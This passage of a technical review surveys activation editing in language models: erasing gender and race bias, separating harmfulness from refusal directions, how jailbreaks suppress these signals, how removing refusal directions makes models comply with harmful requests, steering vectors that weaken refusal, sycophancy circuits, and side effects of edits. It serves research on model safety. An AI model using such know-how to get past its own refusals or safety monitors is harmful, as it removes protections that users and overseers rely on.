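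The bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions a model makes when the same qualifications are paired with a name from each racial group. It is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the decisions always split two against two. Averaging lowered Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring. It lowered LLaMA's score by 32% for admissions but did not work for hiring.

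This score is stricter than a gap in acceptance rates. In Gemma's hiring decisions, the gap between the most and least accepted groups shrank from 7.5 to 1.5 points, a reduction of 80%, while the bias score fell by only 38%. A score of 5.31 means race still changed the decision for more than one in ten sets of qualifications. These changes mostly cancelled out, so they no longer favoured any group much. Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from how they measured bias.

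The edit's poor transfer to other prompts is harder to dismiss. Although directions found on admissions decisions reduced the bias score for hiring decisions by 63%, the edit made Gemma reject almost everyone when the same applicant information appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit did little better than replacing the whole activation with an average.

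Nguyen and Tan trained their directions to reproduce decisions in one prompt format, so the directions may have captured features of that format. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios and all token positions, which should cancel such features. They also used much larger models and edited every layer. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so we do not know which matters most.

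### Silencing gender neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward block multiplies a fixed vector by a number that depends on the input, and adds the result to the residual stream. Silencing the neuron removes that contribution, but other neurons can still add vectors along the same direction. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, found neurons in Llama-7B that make "woman" more likely after "The nurse is a" and "man" more likely after "The guard is a". They silenced 50 neurons, including some in attention heads, after excluding neurons that mattered for other tasks.

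The effect was modest. On WinoGender, which pairs sentences that differ in gender, the gap in how well the model predicted the two versions fell by 15% in Llama-7B and 9% in Vicuna-7B. Accuracy on reading comprehension and arithmetic hardly changed. The filtering was necessary because silencing two neurons that respond to the start of the text cut Llama's reading accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% and its arithmetic accuracy from 51.9% to 7.5%. Yu and Ananiadou did not test hiring or any similar decision.

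Reading and arithmetic tests can also miss damage to a model's knowledge about gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes stereotypes, such as predicting "she" for a nurse, from facts of language, such as predicting "she" for a woman. In Llama-3.1-8B, the components that predicted gender from stereotypes could also fully reproduce the model's predictions of gender from pronouns. Silencing the neurons most responsible for stereotypes sharply reduced the model's accuracy on the factual cases. The model still scored better on some bias tests, because a model that is worse at predicting gender also produces fewer stereotypes.

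### What equal interview rates establish

Equal interview rates mean that neither group has an overall advantage with those résumés and prompts, which may be the most important result for an employer. But individual decisions can still depend on gender, as Nguyen and Tan's hiring results illustrate for race. If ten résumés succeed only with a woman's name and ten others only with a man's, the rates are equal even though gender decided 20 cases. Rates can also be equal because the model has stopped judging candidates. When Nguyen and Tan deleted 500 random dimensions, Gemma rejected every applicant and its bias score was zero.

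A yes-or-no answer can also hide a difference in the underlying score. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution and women score 0.3 standard deviations higher than men. The gap in acceptance rates is about 12 points if the model accepts half of all candidates, but only about 3 points if it accepts 95%, because few candidates are then near the threshold. When Karvonen and Marks made their prompts more realistic, acceptance rates fell and bias appeared. The fall in acceptance may explain part of that bias, but probably not all of it, because the race gap in Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.5 to 3.8 points while acceptance fell only from 93% to 83%.

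In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such hidden differences in three unedited models, using a version of the same hiring task. They subtracted the average activation for statements by novices from the average for statements by experts, and used the resulting direction to score how strongly each model represented a candidate as an expert. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the expertise scores did. The direction also affected decisions in Gemma-2-9B, where steering against it lowered the hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%. The link between expertise scores and decisions is less clear in Llama-3-8B, where rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones.

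Nobody has trained a new gender probe on activations edited by the method of Karvonen and Marks, but the toy example suggests that such a probe could still detect gender. After the midpoint edit, the women's average is (5.96, 2.28) and the men's is (4.04, 3.72). Because the averages still differ, gender is still linearly readable, by the theorem behind LEACE. They differ because dividing by the standard deviations turned u away from the line between the two averages, and the edit, unlike LEACE, does not reverse that rescaling.

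The hiring result is therefore evidence only about the model's behaviour. If gender remains readable, a different prompt or further training might lead the model to use it again.

### When a model needs to know someone's gender

A model should use gender in many tasks. It needs to choose the right pronoun for a woman it has just read about, and a patient's sex matters in questions about ovarian or prostate cancer. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept "queen" and "mother" gendered for this reason. An edit applied at every layer and every token makes no such exceptions. The small losses on MMLU are only weak evidence that the edit doesn't harm performance on these tasks, since few MMLU questions depend on anyone's gender.

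Treating groups identically is not always fair either. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that research has focused too much on identical treatment and that a model should recognise differences between groups when there is a legitimate reason. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether to raise particular groups' representation among university teachers. The answer depends on which groups are underrepresented, so a model needs to distinguish between them to answer well.

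Affine concept editing runs as an extra step while the model processes text, so a developer could switch it on for interview decisions and off for everything else. This isn't possible if the edit is built permanently into the weights. Switching also requires deciding in advance which tasks should ignore gender, and a single conversation may mix those tasks with ones that shouldn't. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to assess a candidate and then to write her a letter.

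## What happens when harmfulness or refusal directions are removed?

Removing a refusal direction makes a chatbot comply with many harmful requests it would otherwise decline. The model probably still represents those requests as harmful, because harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Erasing harmfulness is instead meant to stop a model from producing harmful content, and there is much less evidence that it works. A method called Concept Concentration (COCA) resists attacks well, but it trains the model to identify what is harmful in a request, and its tests do not show that harmfulness has been erased.

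### Recognising harm and declining a request

In a chat model's input, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request and mark where the user's turn ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. They located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

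| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to accepted requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |

At the end of the request, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, they reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

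This helps explain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. *HARC* (2026) reports that others suppress the harmfulness direction instead, before the model writes its first token.

Steering gives causal evidence that the models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

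The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because steering with it produced the opposite of a refusal. The second result is weaker evidence. In a comment on the team's LessWrong post of the same title, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words associated with refusing. But "No" may be one of those words, so the model could have answered "No" even if steering had also changed its judgement of the request.

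### Would deleting harmfulness make a model safer?

Zhao and colleagues added directions but did not delete them. Their results still suggest that deleting the harmfulness signal could be risky. If the signal helps trigger refusal, deleting it while the model reads a harmful request could make the model more likely to comply. Deleting it would improve safety only if the model also needed it to write harmful content.

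In the 13-model benchmark, Avitan and colleagues erased safety labels almost completely, but they edited only stored activations, so the result does not show how the edit would change a model's responses. Removing a single direction may also not be enough, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A direction derived from a label that covers 19 categories of harm, like the one in PKU-SafeRLHF, could therefore fit some of them poorly.

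Both teams propose using the harmfulness signal instead of removing it. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. On prompts that use persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests. It may also remain after a refusal direction is removed, in which case a monitor could still detect harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

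*HARC* fine-tunes a model to link its harmfulness and refusal directions, both while it reads the prompt and while it writes the response. The paper reports that this gave the best trade-off between robustness, general ability and usability of the methods it compared, and did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. The same method found both directions in all five model families tested.

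### One refusal direction or several?

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. Later studies found several.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of request in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The requests included harmful ones, harmless ones that look dangerous, and ones that were ambiguous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for ambiguous or impossible requests.

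Yet steering along almost any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the reported strengths, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide differences between the directions. But the same pattern appeared in a case where the effect was weaker. On a test set where the unedited models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, the direction for incomplete requests raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rates to 65% for harmful prompts and 70% for harmless ones. The corresponding direction in Qwen-7B hardly changed either rate.

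The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to responses emphasizing that the model isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests led to brief statements of confusion. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to show that many kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features are specific to a style or subject.

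A simple model shows how different directions could have the same effect when added but not when removed. Suppose the direction for each kind of refusal is the sum of a shared part c and a specific part, s₁ for the first kind and s₂ for the second. If all three parts are perpendicular and equally long, the two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Adding either one also adds c, which makes refusal more likely. But if we project the first direction out of an activation c + s₂, the result is

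½c + s₂ − ½s₁,

so half of the shared part remains.

Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for ambiguous, incomplete or impossible requests. The claim about safety refusals is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which removing the safety direction reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals on a mixed set of harmful prompts, depending on the model.

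*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) took a different approach and searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region is a cone, made up of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ

in which the vectors b are perpendicular and no weight λ is negative. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested. But because it selected directions for their effect on refusal, it does not show that the unedited models use all of them.

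### The argument that harmfulness cannot be erased harmlessly

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced COCA. They argue that it is needed because harmfulness can be erased without damaging useful abilities if it is linearly encoded, as LEACE shows, but such erasure is infeasible in general. A later version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, makes the same claim.

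The 2025 version gives a proof. Let h be an activation with finite variance and an average of μ, and let z be a harmfulness label that is statistically dependent on h. Let r be any edit, linear or not, whose output is independent of z. The theorem states that unless r gives the same output for every activation,

E‖r(h) − h‖² > E‖h − μ‖²,

where E denotes an average over the data. In other words, any edit that completely erases harmfulness but keeps some other information would change the activations more than replacing them all with their average.

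The proof expands the left-hand side into three terms:

E‖r(h) − μ‖² + E‖h − μ‖² − 2E[(r(h) − μ)·(h − μ)].

The theorem follows if the last term is zero, because the first term is positive for any edit whose output varies. But the last term depends on how r(h) varies with h, so an edit that keeps useful information can make it large. Yang and colleagues argue that the term is zero because r(h) is independent of z, but this doesn't follow from independence.

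An earlier example refutes the theorem. The number s is 3 or −3 with the concept and 1 or −1 without it, with all four values equally likely. One edit replaces every positive s with 2 and every negative s with −2. The result is independent of the concept, and each value moves by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. A second edit replaces every s with the average, zero, and its mean squared change is 5. According to the theorem, the first edit should change the values more than the second. The three terms of the expansion are 4, 5 and −8, and the proof mistakenly sets the last one to zero.

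The theorem also contradicts the linear result it is meant to complement, because it does not assume that the concept is nonlinearly encoded. In the LEACE example with four activations, the edit made the activations independent of the concept with a mean squared change of 1, compared with 3 if all four were replaced with their average.

Yang and colleagues also compare the linear and general cases using different goals. They require only linear guardedness in the linear case, although they call it independence, and full independence in the general case.

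It is still plausible to make the weaker claim that erasing harmfulness will remove some useful information wherever the two are correlated, and that a good nonlinear edit may be very hard to find. But *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that some information can in general survive perfect erasure, and calculates how much. The failed proof does not affect COCA's experimental results, which need a separate assessment.

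### Training the model to identify harm first

COCA changes the training data so that the model names any unsafe concepts before it responds. Each training response reasons about the request, lists the concepts involved and checks whether any are unsafe. It refuses if any are, and otherwise answers normally. GPT-4o wrote these annotations for a dataset of 10,000 illegal instructions and 60,000 helpful ones.

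Yang and colleagues then trained two kinds of edit on these examples. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT changes activations within a small subspace. Both learn whatever change makes the model more likely to produce the training responses, rather than deleting a direction chosen in advance.

Yang and colleagues expect this training to concentrate harmfulness in a linear subspace, where linear edits can remove it. Their second proof uses a simplified model with a linear classifier for harmfulness. Under certain approximations, including that activations vary equally in every direction, the covariance between the activations and the harmfulness label points along the classifier's weights. However, the covariance between activations and a yes-or-no label is always a single vector, whether or not the concept is concentrated, so the result does not rule out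 nonlinear information about harmfulness elsewhere.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The familiar attacks were 400 direct requests for harmful help. The unfamiliar ones were six kinds of jailbreak, including role-play and requests disguised as code or written in a cipher. A safety classifier judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For the unfamiliar attacks, this is an average over the six kinds.

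| Edit and training data | Llama-3.1-8B, familiar | Llama-3.1-8B, unfamiliar | Qwen-2.5-7B, familiar | Qwen-2.5-7B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT, ordinary data | 6.0 | 44.3 | 6.5 | 39.5 |
| ReFT, COCA data | 0.7 | 22.4 | 2.7 | 20.6 |
| LoFiT, ordinary data | 2.5 | 44.9 | 6.0 | 40.0 |
| LoFiT, other reasoning data | 0.0 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| LoFiT, COCA data | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 16.9 |
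| Circuit breakers | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Affine concept editing | 3.2 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |

With ordinary data, both trained edits stopped nearly all familiar attacks but failed against about two in five unfamiliar ones. COCA data cut the failure rate on unfamiliar attacks by roughly half or more. Attacks disguised as code still succeeded 36.0% of the time against Llama with LoFiT and COCA data, and 42.5% against Qwen.

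Unfamiliar attacks succeeded less often against the last two methods in the table, but these methods also made the model worse at other tasks. Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks used to reduce bias in hiring, lowered Llama's average score on five mathematics and coding tests to 7.3%. With LoFiT and COCA data, the score was 44.3%. A model too damaged to solve simple problems may also be unable to give harmful help, so its resistance to attacks is weak evidence that harmfulness was erased.

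Circuit breakers train a model to divert harmful activations into unrelated ones. This preserved scores on mathematics and coding, but the model produced repetitive or malformed text for 14.5% of the direct harmful requests and for all 200 cipher prompts. COCA data only slightly reduced the success rates of attacks against circuit breakers, to 7.0% for Llama and 6.4% for Qwen.

COCA also made models less likely to refuse safe requests. Qwen refused 21.2% of 250 such requests with COCA data and 32.8% with ordinary data, so the improvement in safety was not due to a general increase in refusals.

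It is less clear that the improvement came from concentrating harmfulness in a linear subspace. Models trained on COCA data write out their reasoning before they answer, which may be what helps. Training with LoFiT on another dataset of safety reasoning produced about four fifths of COCA's improvement on unfamiliar attacks in Llama and over nine tenths in Qwen. When Yang and colleagues replaced specific parts of the written reasoning with generic ones, the attack success rate rose by 3.5 to 36 percentage points. The details of the reasoning therefore matter, but this does not show that they work by changing the geometry of the activations.

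The main evidence about geometry is a set of two-dimensional plots in which harmful and helpful requests look better separated after COCA training. Clearer separation makes harmfulness easier to detect in the activations, which is the opposite of what erasure is meant to do. Yang and colleagues do not report training new probes on the edited activations, so their results are about behaviour.

### How much of refusal and sycophancy passes through one direction?

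Steering along a direction can control a behaviour even if the unedited model produces that behaviour mostly in other ways. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) examined this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between the model's attention heads, feed-forward blocks and other parts. They also measured each activation's coordinate, or component, along a direction.

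For refusal, they disabled 3,000 connections that help produce the refusal coordinate, then restored either the coordinate alone or the whole activation at one layer. The table shows the average log-odds that a reply to a harmful request would begin with a refusal. Positive values mean refusal is more likely than not.

| Condition | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 4.943 |
| Connections disabled | −9.734 |
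| Connections disabled, coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Connections disabled, whole activation restored | 4.943 |

Disabling the connections reduced the log-odds by 14.677, and restoring the single coordinate brought back 13.833 of that, or 94.2%. Disabling random sets of connections had almost no effect.

For sycophancy, the researchers gave the model the same questions under two instructions, one to be sycophantic and one not to be. They measured how much the sycophantic instruction shifted the model's preference from a stored normal answer to a stored sycophantic one. They then replaced parts of the model's activations at one layer with the corresponding parts from the run with the opposite instruction.

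| Part replaced | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| Coordinate along the sycophancy direction | 29.73% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.51% |
| Whole activation | 80.80% |

### Why 94.2% and 29.7% are not directly comparable

The refusal test measures whether one coordinate is enough to restore a behaviour after damage, while the sycophancy test measures how much of an effect disappears without one coordinate. Their results can differ greatly for the same behaviour. Suppose the strength of refusal equals the larger of two signals, and both signals are 1. Disabling both and then restoring one brings refusal back completely, but removing only one from the undamaged model leaves refusal unchanged.

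The design of the refusal test also makes a high score more likely. The researchers chose the 3,000 connections because they help to rebuild the refusal coordinate after projection. Disabling them therefore damages that coordinate specifically, so restoring the coordinate should undo much of the effect. The sycophancy test instead compares two natural instructions, which can change many aspects of the model's processing.

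The measurements also differ, since the refusal score concerns only how a reply begins, while the sycophancy score compares complete stored answers. Log-odds of −9.734 correspond to a probability below one in 10,000, yet the model still refused 20.3% of harmful requests when it wrote freely with the connections disabled. Refusals can evidently start in ways that the log-odds do not capture. The researchers restored the coordinate only in the log-odds test, so the 94.2% result does not show that restoring one coordinate would bring back refusals in full responses.

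In the sycophancy results, replacing everything in the activation except the chosen coordinate removed more of the instruction's effect than replacing that coordinate alone, so most of what the instruction changed was probably outside that direction. Replacing the whole activation still left about a fifth of the effect, so some of the instruction's influence must have reached the answer by another route.

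A separate comparison also suggests that refusal is more concentrated than sycophancy. A connected circuit with 699 of 260,956 possible connections reproduced 98.8% of the refusal coordinate. For a sycophancy direction taken from the prompt, the first connected circuit to pass the researchers' 85% threshold had 16,451 connections. For one taken from the responses, the largest circuit tested had 14,656 connections and reproduced only 77.1% of the coordinate. The researchers disturbed the coordinates differently for the two behaviours, which also affects these figures.

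Steering can nevertheless control sycophancy through a fairly small circuit. Steering against the response direction lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and letting the effect spread through only 2,998 connections gave almost the same score, 39.4. But a circuit of 9,776 of the connections that normally produce instructed sycophancy was not enough to reproduce it, while a circuit of 99,979 largely reproduced it.

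Projecting out the response direction might therefore make this model less sycophantic while leaving much of the normal mechanism intact. The experiment covers only one model, and only sycophancy produced by explicit instructions, which may work differently from a model's spontaneous tendency to agree. A fairer comparison would apply both the restoration test and the replacement test to each behaviour, using complete responses.

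## Which other behaviours change after such an edit?

Suppressing refusal tends to make models more sycophantic and worse at simple moral judgements, but hardly changes their scores on reasoning tests. Edits that reduce bias or hallucination have smaller side effects, which vary between models and are hard to predict. The broadest evidence comes from *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl.

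### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

Siu and colleagues edited Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B separately to suppress refusal, to reduce social bias, and to reduce hallucination, which covers both unsupported claims and claims that contradict a supplied text. After each edit, they also tested the other behaviours, using 18 datasets in all. Four of the tests concern social behaviour: sycophancy, favouring a company's own products, claiming human traits, and befriending users to keep them talking. Others cover reasoning, truthfulness, moral judgement and political opinions. They did not edit sycophancy directly, so they measured it only as a side effect of the other edits.

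Two of the five methods compared, plain projection and affine concept editing, remove a component. Affine concept editing here sets the component to its average in the contrasting examples. The other three methods add a multiple of a direction and differ mainly in how they find that direction.

Entanglement is the benchmark's measure of side effects:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²),

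where the average covers the tests that the edit was not meant to affect. If three scores change by 0, 0 and −12 points, entanglement is √(144/3), or about 6.9 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight, and it counts improvements the same as losses. The researchers therefore also separated the two, and found that harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total.

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined across models and methods. It leaves out political opinions, where neither direction counts as harmful.

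| Behaviour measured | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Truthfulness | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

### Suppressing refusal had the largest side effects

After refusal suppression, 99% of the squared change in social behaviours was for the worse, and sycophancy and befriending users both worsened significantly. Part of this may be a direct result of losing refusal. For example, a model can avoid reinforcing a user's prejudices by declining to go along with them, so a model that no longer declines anything will do worse on a test of that behaviour.

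The average of 12.9 points probably understates the side effects of a successful edit, because it includes three methods that barely changed the target behaviour, and such weak edits have few side effects. On validation prompts, these three methods, which add a direction, left compliance with harmful requests below 7%, while the two that remove a component raised it to between 54% and 80%. If the three weak methods had changed no social behaviours, the other two would have had an entanglement of roughly 20 points.

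Truthfulness seems to be an exception, because improvements made up 70% of the squared change. However, this category combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether a model distorts an opinion when asked to rephrase it, so a gain on one could hide a loss on the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found that projecting out a difference-of-means refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points in seven models. The loss was 40% smaller on average with a direction trained to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged, so side effects depend partly on which direction researchers choose.

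The reasoning results are only partly reassuring. Models answered these questions with a single token, so the tests do not show whether they could still work through a long problem. In a separate test on long documents, scores changed by at most 6.1 points. But the unedited Llama scored only 26.1% on these four-option questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

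### Bias, hallucination and differences between models

Edits to reduce bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, and sometimes reduced one kind of bias while increasing another. In Qwen, an edit that made answers less stereotyped could also make the model worse at rejecting toxic statements about demographic groups. Two of the methods for steering Llama towards better moral judgement also increased both kinds of bias.

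The same edit could have opposite effects in different models. An edit that reduced contradictions with a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the benchmark, political answers shifted by up to 25% to the right and 28% to the left. These figures compare the probabilities of the answer letters, because about two thirds of Llama's written answers were invalid. The figures may therefore not reflect what the model would write.

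Two methods with the same goal both reduced unsupported claims in Llama, but one also reduced contradictions with supplied texts while the other increased them.

### Directions that overlap

One cause of side effects is that the directions for two behaviours are often not perpendicular. Let u and v be two such directions, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3. Removing 10 units along u changes the component along v by

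v·(h − 10u) − v·h = −10(u·v) = −3.

Projection removes u·h units instead of 10, so the component along v falls by 0.3 times that amount.

A cosine of 0.3 is large for vectors with this many dimensions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016. Yet *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports absolute cosines between 0.04 and 0.68 for pairs of personality traits. Training does not necessarily remove the overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that learned features became closer to perpendicular only when the training penalised overlap.

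Reducing sycophancy can also reduce warmth. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that subtracting a sycophancy direction in Llama 2 7B Chat lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth direction at the same time raised warmth only to 30.0.

The researchers then switched to coordinates in which each behaviour has its own axis. Warmth rose to 42.0, and the sycophancy score of the combined edit did not change. The gain probably comes from how the method sets the strength of each edit rather than from the new coordinates, because adding a fixed amount along one of the new axes still adds the same multiple of the original vector to the activation.

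A more direct remedy is to subtract from one direction its component along the other. This removes the overlap at the edited layer, but the edit may need the shared component to work. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, making all the trait directions perpendicular to one another substantially weakened their effect on behaviour.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Later layers can combine signals that are perpendicular where the edit takes place. Suppose an activation has a component a = 10 along one direction and b = 3 along a perpendicular one, and a unit in a later layer computes

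max(0, a + b − 10).

Before the edit, the unit outputs 3. Projecting out the first direction leaves b unchanged but reduces the output to max(0, 0 + 3 − 10) = 0. If the model uses b only through this unit, the second behaviour disappears even though its own direction is intact.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found such interactions between perpendicular directions in real models. It therefore proposes a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that editing either direction also leave the other's signal unchanged in later layers.

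Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that overlap is not the whole explanation. They steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and had another model score the responses for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 points for a random direction. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variation.

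Among pairs of behaviours with significant side effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because u·v equals v·u. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%.

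### Harmless-looking edits can weaken refusal

An edit that seems harmless can be dangerous if its direction overlaps with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models. The more a vector pointed away from the refusal direction, the more it increased the success of jailbreak attacks. In five of the models, the cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in this effect, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

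Steering towards sycophancy was among the edits that generally weakened refusal. Subtracting sycophancy may therefore make a model refuse more requests, possibly including harmless ones. Edits that don't target social behaviour can also weaken safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models to write in JSON, a data format, made them more vulnerable to attack.

Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction reduced the vector's effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers regenerate the removed component.

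In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) instead trained a direction and removed it from each steering vector to try to restore refusal while preserving the vector's intended effect. The table shows the average attack success rate, where lower is safer.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
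| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The harmful part of these vectors was therefore largely separable from the useful part, but the known refusal direction did not capture the harmful part. The test covered three steered behaviours, so the two parts may not separate as well in other edits.

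Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. This seems to conflict with the strong relationship in the March 2026 study by Li and colleagues, but the two tests differ considerably. The strong relationship comes from harmful requests combined with an attack, and the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues tested about 50 behaviours, using mostly ordinary or borderline requests. A large overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a warning sign, but an edit with little overlap may still be unsafe.

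### What a short list of control tests can miss

The most obvious gap is any behaviour that nobody tested. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the detection of harmful intent affected only nine of the 66 other behaviours that Ong and colleagues scored. A test of five of the 66, chosen at random, would miss all nine about 47% of the time. MMLU scores revealed a loss of knowledge after some gender edits, but MMLU does not measure warmth or deference to users.

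A test of the right behaviour can also miss rare changes. Siu and colleagues used about 110 prompts for each social behaviour. If an edit causes a serious failure on one prompt in 1,000, a test of that size has about a 90% chance of missing it. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, and the model that scores the answers makes mistakes.

A broader check, which doesn't require choosing a behaviour in advance, compares the edited and unedited models' next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues discarded any edit that changed these probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. But all the edits used for the table above passed the filter, including those that made models more sycophantic. The filter used only the first token of each response, so it could miss changes that appear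 later or only on other kinds of prompt.

Applying an edit only when a prompt resembles those it targets reduced side effects, but not reliably. The condition for the bias edit triggered too often because bias prompts resembled ordinary instructions. In Llama, even a conditional edit against hallucination weakened refusal and increased bias.

Tests should also vary the strength of the edit and the kind of prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures in two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. When prompts were in languages other than English, the intended effect often survived, but answers became less fluent and less relevant. No activation-editing method had a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. These experiments added concepts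 to a model's answers, so the comparison may differ for edits that remove concepts.

Some tests have to match the edit. For example, a gender edit should be tested on tasks where gender matters, and a sycophancy edit on cases where the user makes a valid correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that an edit against sycophancy should preserve the model's ability to update.

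Forecasting side effects can help decide which other behaviours to test. Ong and colleagues estimated how a direction would pass through later layers, using only text from the unedited model. For the 10% of side effects they predicted to be largest, they correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. The forecasts were less useful for identifying the largest effects, which depended more on how sensitive each behaviour was to steering in general.

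## Why can an erased concept remain or return?

An erased concept can persist or return because the edit removed only part of it, later layers recompute it, other components compensate, or further training rebuilds it. This can happen even if no nonlinear information about the concept remains at the edited layer and no multiclass classifier re-exposes it. Most experiments on compensation and retraining concern factual recall or grammar, so they show only what could happen after an edit to sycophancy, gender or safety directions.

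### Later layers can recompute the concept

An edit changes only the activations it is applied to. Suppose a model is given "Maria told the surgeon that" and a researcher erases gender from the last token's activation at layer 10. The activation for "Maria" still contains gender, and the next attention block can copy it to the last token. Erasing gender from every token at layer 10 makes this harder. But if the activations still identify the name, a later feed-forward block can use it to reconstruct the gender.

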